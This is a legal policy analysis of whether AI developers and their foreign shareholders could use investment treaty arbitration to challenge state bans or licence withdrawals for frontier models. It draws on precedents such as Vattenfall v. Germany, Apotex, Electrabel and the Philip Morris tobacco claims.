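Local operators may have better claims than the banned supplier. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, because the removal went beyond ordinary regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). TDC NET brought its claim under Danish law, not a treaty. A hospital or bank forced to remove a banned AI model from systems it had already paid for might make a similar claim.

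### Germany's nuclear settlement

In 2010 Germany extended the working lives of its nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it immediately closed eight reactors and ordered the others to shut by 2022. Vattenfall, an energy company owned by the Swedish state, held stakes in two of the eight. In 2012 it brought an ICSID claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. The amount claimed eventually reached about €4.7 billion.

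The energy companies also went to Germany's Constitutional Court. In 2016 the court largely upheld the phase-out but ruled that companies were entitled to compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer produce and for money they had spent in reliance on the 2010 extension. In 2020 it found that the government still had not properly arranged this compensation. The next year Germany agreed to pay four companies €2.43 billion, including €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, and they dropped their cases. The last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy shortage.

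The treaty claim was probably not the main reason for the payment. RWE, which, as a German company, could not bring a treaty claim against Germany, received €880 million in the same settlement. Vattenfall's claim may have improved its bargaining position, but no tribunal ruled that Germany had broken the treaty.

Governments face a similar risk if they approve a frontier model and later withdraw the approval. Suppose a state licenses a model for five years, the developer builds a data centre because of the licence, and the state cancels the licence after a year because of a general change in policy. The developer could claim the money it spent in reliance on the licence. Its claim would be much weaker if the licence allowed cancellation when new tests showed a serious danger, because the developer could not then have expected to keep the licence for the full five years.

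### Whether an online model is an investment

Many people use frontier models in countries where the developer has no office, staff or servers. An American developer might, for example, sell subscriptions from California to customers in Uruguay. If Uruguay blocked the model, the developer would probably have no investment there for the investment treaty between the United States and Uruguay to protect.

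In *Apotex v. United States* (2013), a Canadian drug maker complained about how American authorities and courts had treated its applications to sell generic medicines. Apotex had spent millions of dollars preparing the applications, but the tribunal dismissed the case because the company had developed and made the drugs in Canada and was simply an exporter to the United States, not an investor there. A developer that trains and runs a model abroad seems to be in much the same position.

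The developer could point to its trademark or software copyright, which treaties often list as investments. But the tribunal in *Bridgestone v. Panama* (2017) said that merely registering a trademark is not an investment, although using it in a local business can be. A copyright claim is no easier, because many countries have not settled whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights. Tribunals also commonly look for money or other resources committed in the host country for some time and at some risk.

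A local subsidiary with employees, long-term contracts and leased computing power would probably qualify as a protected investment. The developer would still face the objection Sweden raised against Huawei's claim, that owning a local business does not give an investor the right to sell every future product. A tribunal might accept that the subsidiary is protected and still find that the developer never had a right to release its next model.

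### Three possible claimants

If an American developer owns data centres in an EU country and has to stop offering its model in the EU, whether it can bring a claim against that country depends heavily on which country it is. The United States has investment treaties with nine EU members, all in central or eastern Europe, including Poland and Romania. It has no treaty that allows such claims against Ireland, Germany, France or Sweden.

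The developer could not easily solve this by using a Dutch holding company, because EU law does not allow an investor from one member state to take another member state to arbitration. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* describes a claim against Poland by four investors from EU countries and one from Switzerland. A lower court had declared the whole award invalid, but the Supreme Court let the Swiss investor's part stand. A Swiss holding company might therefore work, if the developer set it up before the dispute was foreseeable.

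If the data centres were in Poland, the developer would have an investment there and a treaty to claim under. It would struggle to prove expropriation, because it could still use the buildings to serve customers outside the EU or rent them to others. Poland could also argue that the European Commission, not Poland, had banned the model. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), a tribunal held that Hungary was not liable for doing what a binding Commission decision required. The developer would have a better claim if Polish officials had promised in writing that it could run that model there.

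A Chinese developer can use more treaties in Europe but may have no investment there for them to protect. Before Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind it told the authority that they did not operate in Italy. They may have said this to avoid European privacy law, but it would badly damage a claim that they had an investment in Italy. A Chinese company with a European subsidiary and customers under contract would be in much the same position as Huawei. It could argue discrimination if an American model with the same security flaws stayed on sale.

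Many older Chinese investment treaties allow arbitration only over how much compensation a state owes for expropriation. An investor may be able to avoid this limit through a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise to treat it as well as investors from any other country. The Swedish Supreme Court's *An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent* (2026) reports a June 2026 ruling that such a clause let an investor use the better arbitration terms of another treaty. Tribunals elsewhere have disagreed about this, and the result depends on each clause's wording. China and the United States never concluded an investment treaty, so a Chinese developer banned in the United States has none to rely on.

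An American developer cannot bring a treaty claim against an American rule, since these treaties protect only foreign investors, but its foreign shareholders might be able to. GIC, a Singapore state fund, has invested in Anthropic, and the free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore allows investor claims. GIC could in principle claim that a state law had destroyed the value of its shares. The federal government would have to defend the case, as it did when Methanex challenged California's ban on a fuel additive. But a duty to publish a safety framework would barely reduce a frontier developer's value.

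Shareholders have already tried this tactic in a technology dispute. In January 2026, the American investment firms that sought tariffs over South Korea's treatment of Coupang also notified Korea that they intended to bring treaty claims. Uber sent Colombia a similar notice after a regulator ordered it in December 2019 to stop its ride service. Uber left in February 2020 and returned within weeks under a different business model, and a court overturned the order that June. The court's decision probably explains the outcome better than the treaty threat does.

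### Whether the threat of arbitration deters regulators

Critics argue that investor claims discourage governments from passing rules they are entitled to pass. The clearest evidence for this comes from New Zealand. In February 2013 its government said it would introduce plain packaging, but only after the legal challenges to Australia's law were resolved. Parliament passed the measure in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris lost its claim against Australia. Uruguay also considered softening its rules in 2010, and a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg then helped pay for its defence.

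In an earlier claim, from 2009, Vattenfall sought €1.4 billion from Germany over limits on how a coal power station near Hamburg could use river water. It dropped the claim after the authorities relaxed the limits. Vattenfall was also suing in a local court, so the treaty claim may not have been decisive.

Evidence is mixed on whether investor claims deter governments from regulating. Carolina Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) found that, while cases were undecided, governments tended to delay tobacco rules similar to those under challenge. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott (2016) interviewed Canadian officials, some of whom described checking new environmental proposals for trade and investment risks. But Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis found no clear evidence that treaty claims had reduced Canadian regulation of health, safety and the environment.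 Studies of this kind could easily miss some deterrence, because rules that officials never propose leave little trace.

The evidence suggests that pending claims can delay a new kind of rule, particularly in smaller countries, but determined governments usually keep their rules. Legal costs partly explain the delay. Australia reportedly spent about A$24 million on its defence against Philip Morris and recovered only half. Philip Morris spent roughly $25 million on its case against Uruguay, more than it could expect to win, which makes sense if it also hoped to discourage other countries from adopting similar rules.

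Deterrence is therefore a small problem for California or the EU and a larger one for a country of a few million people that wants to be the first to restrict frontier models. Such a country could reduce the risk of claims by applying its rule to all comparable models, recording its reasons for the rule and avoiding promises to individual developers. It could also change its treaties. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada and Australia, lets governments block investor claims over tobacco control, and future treaties could do the same for AI safety rules.
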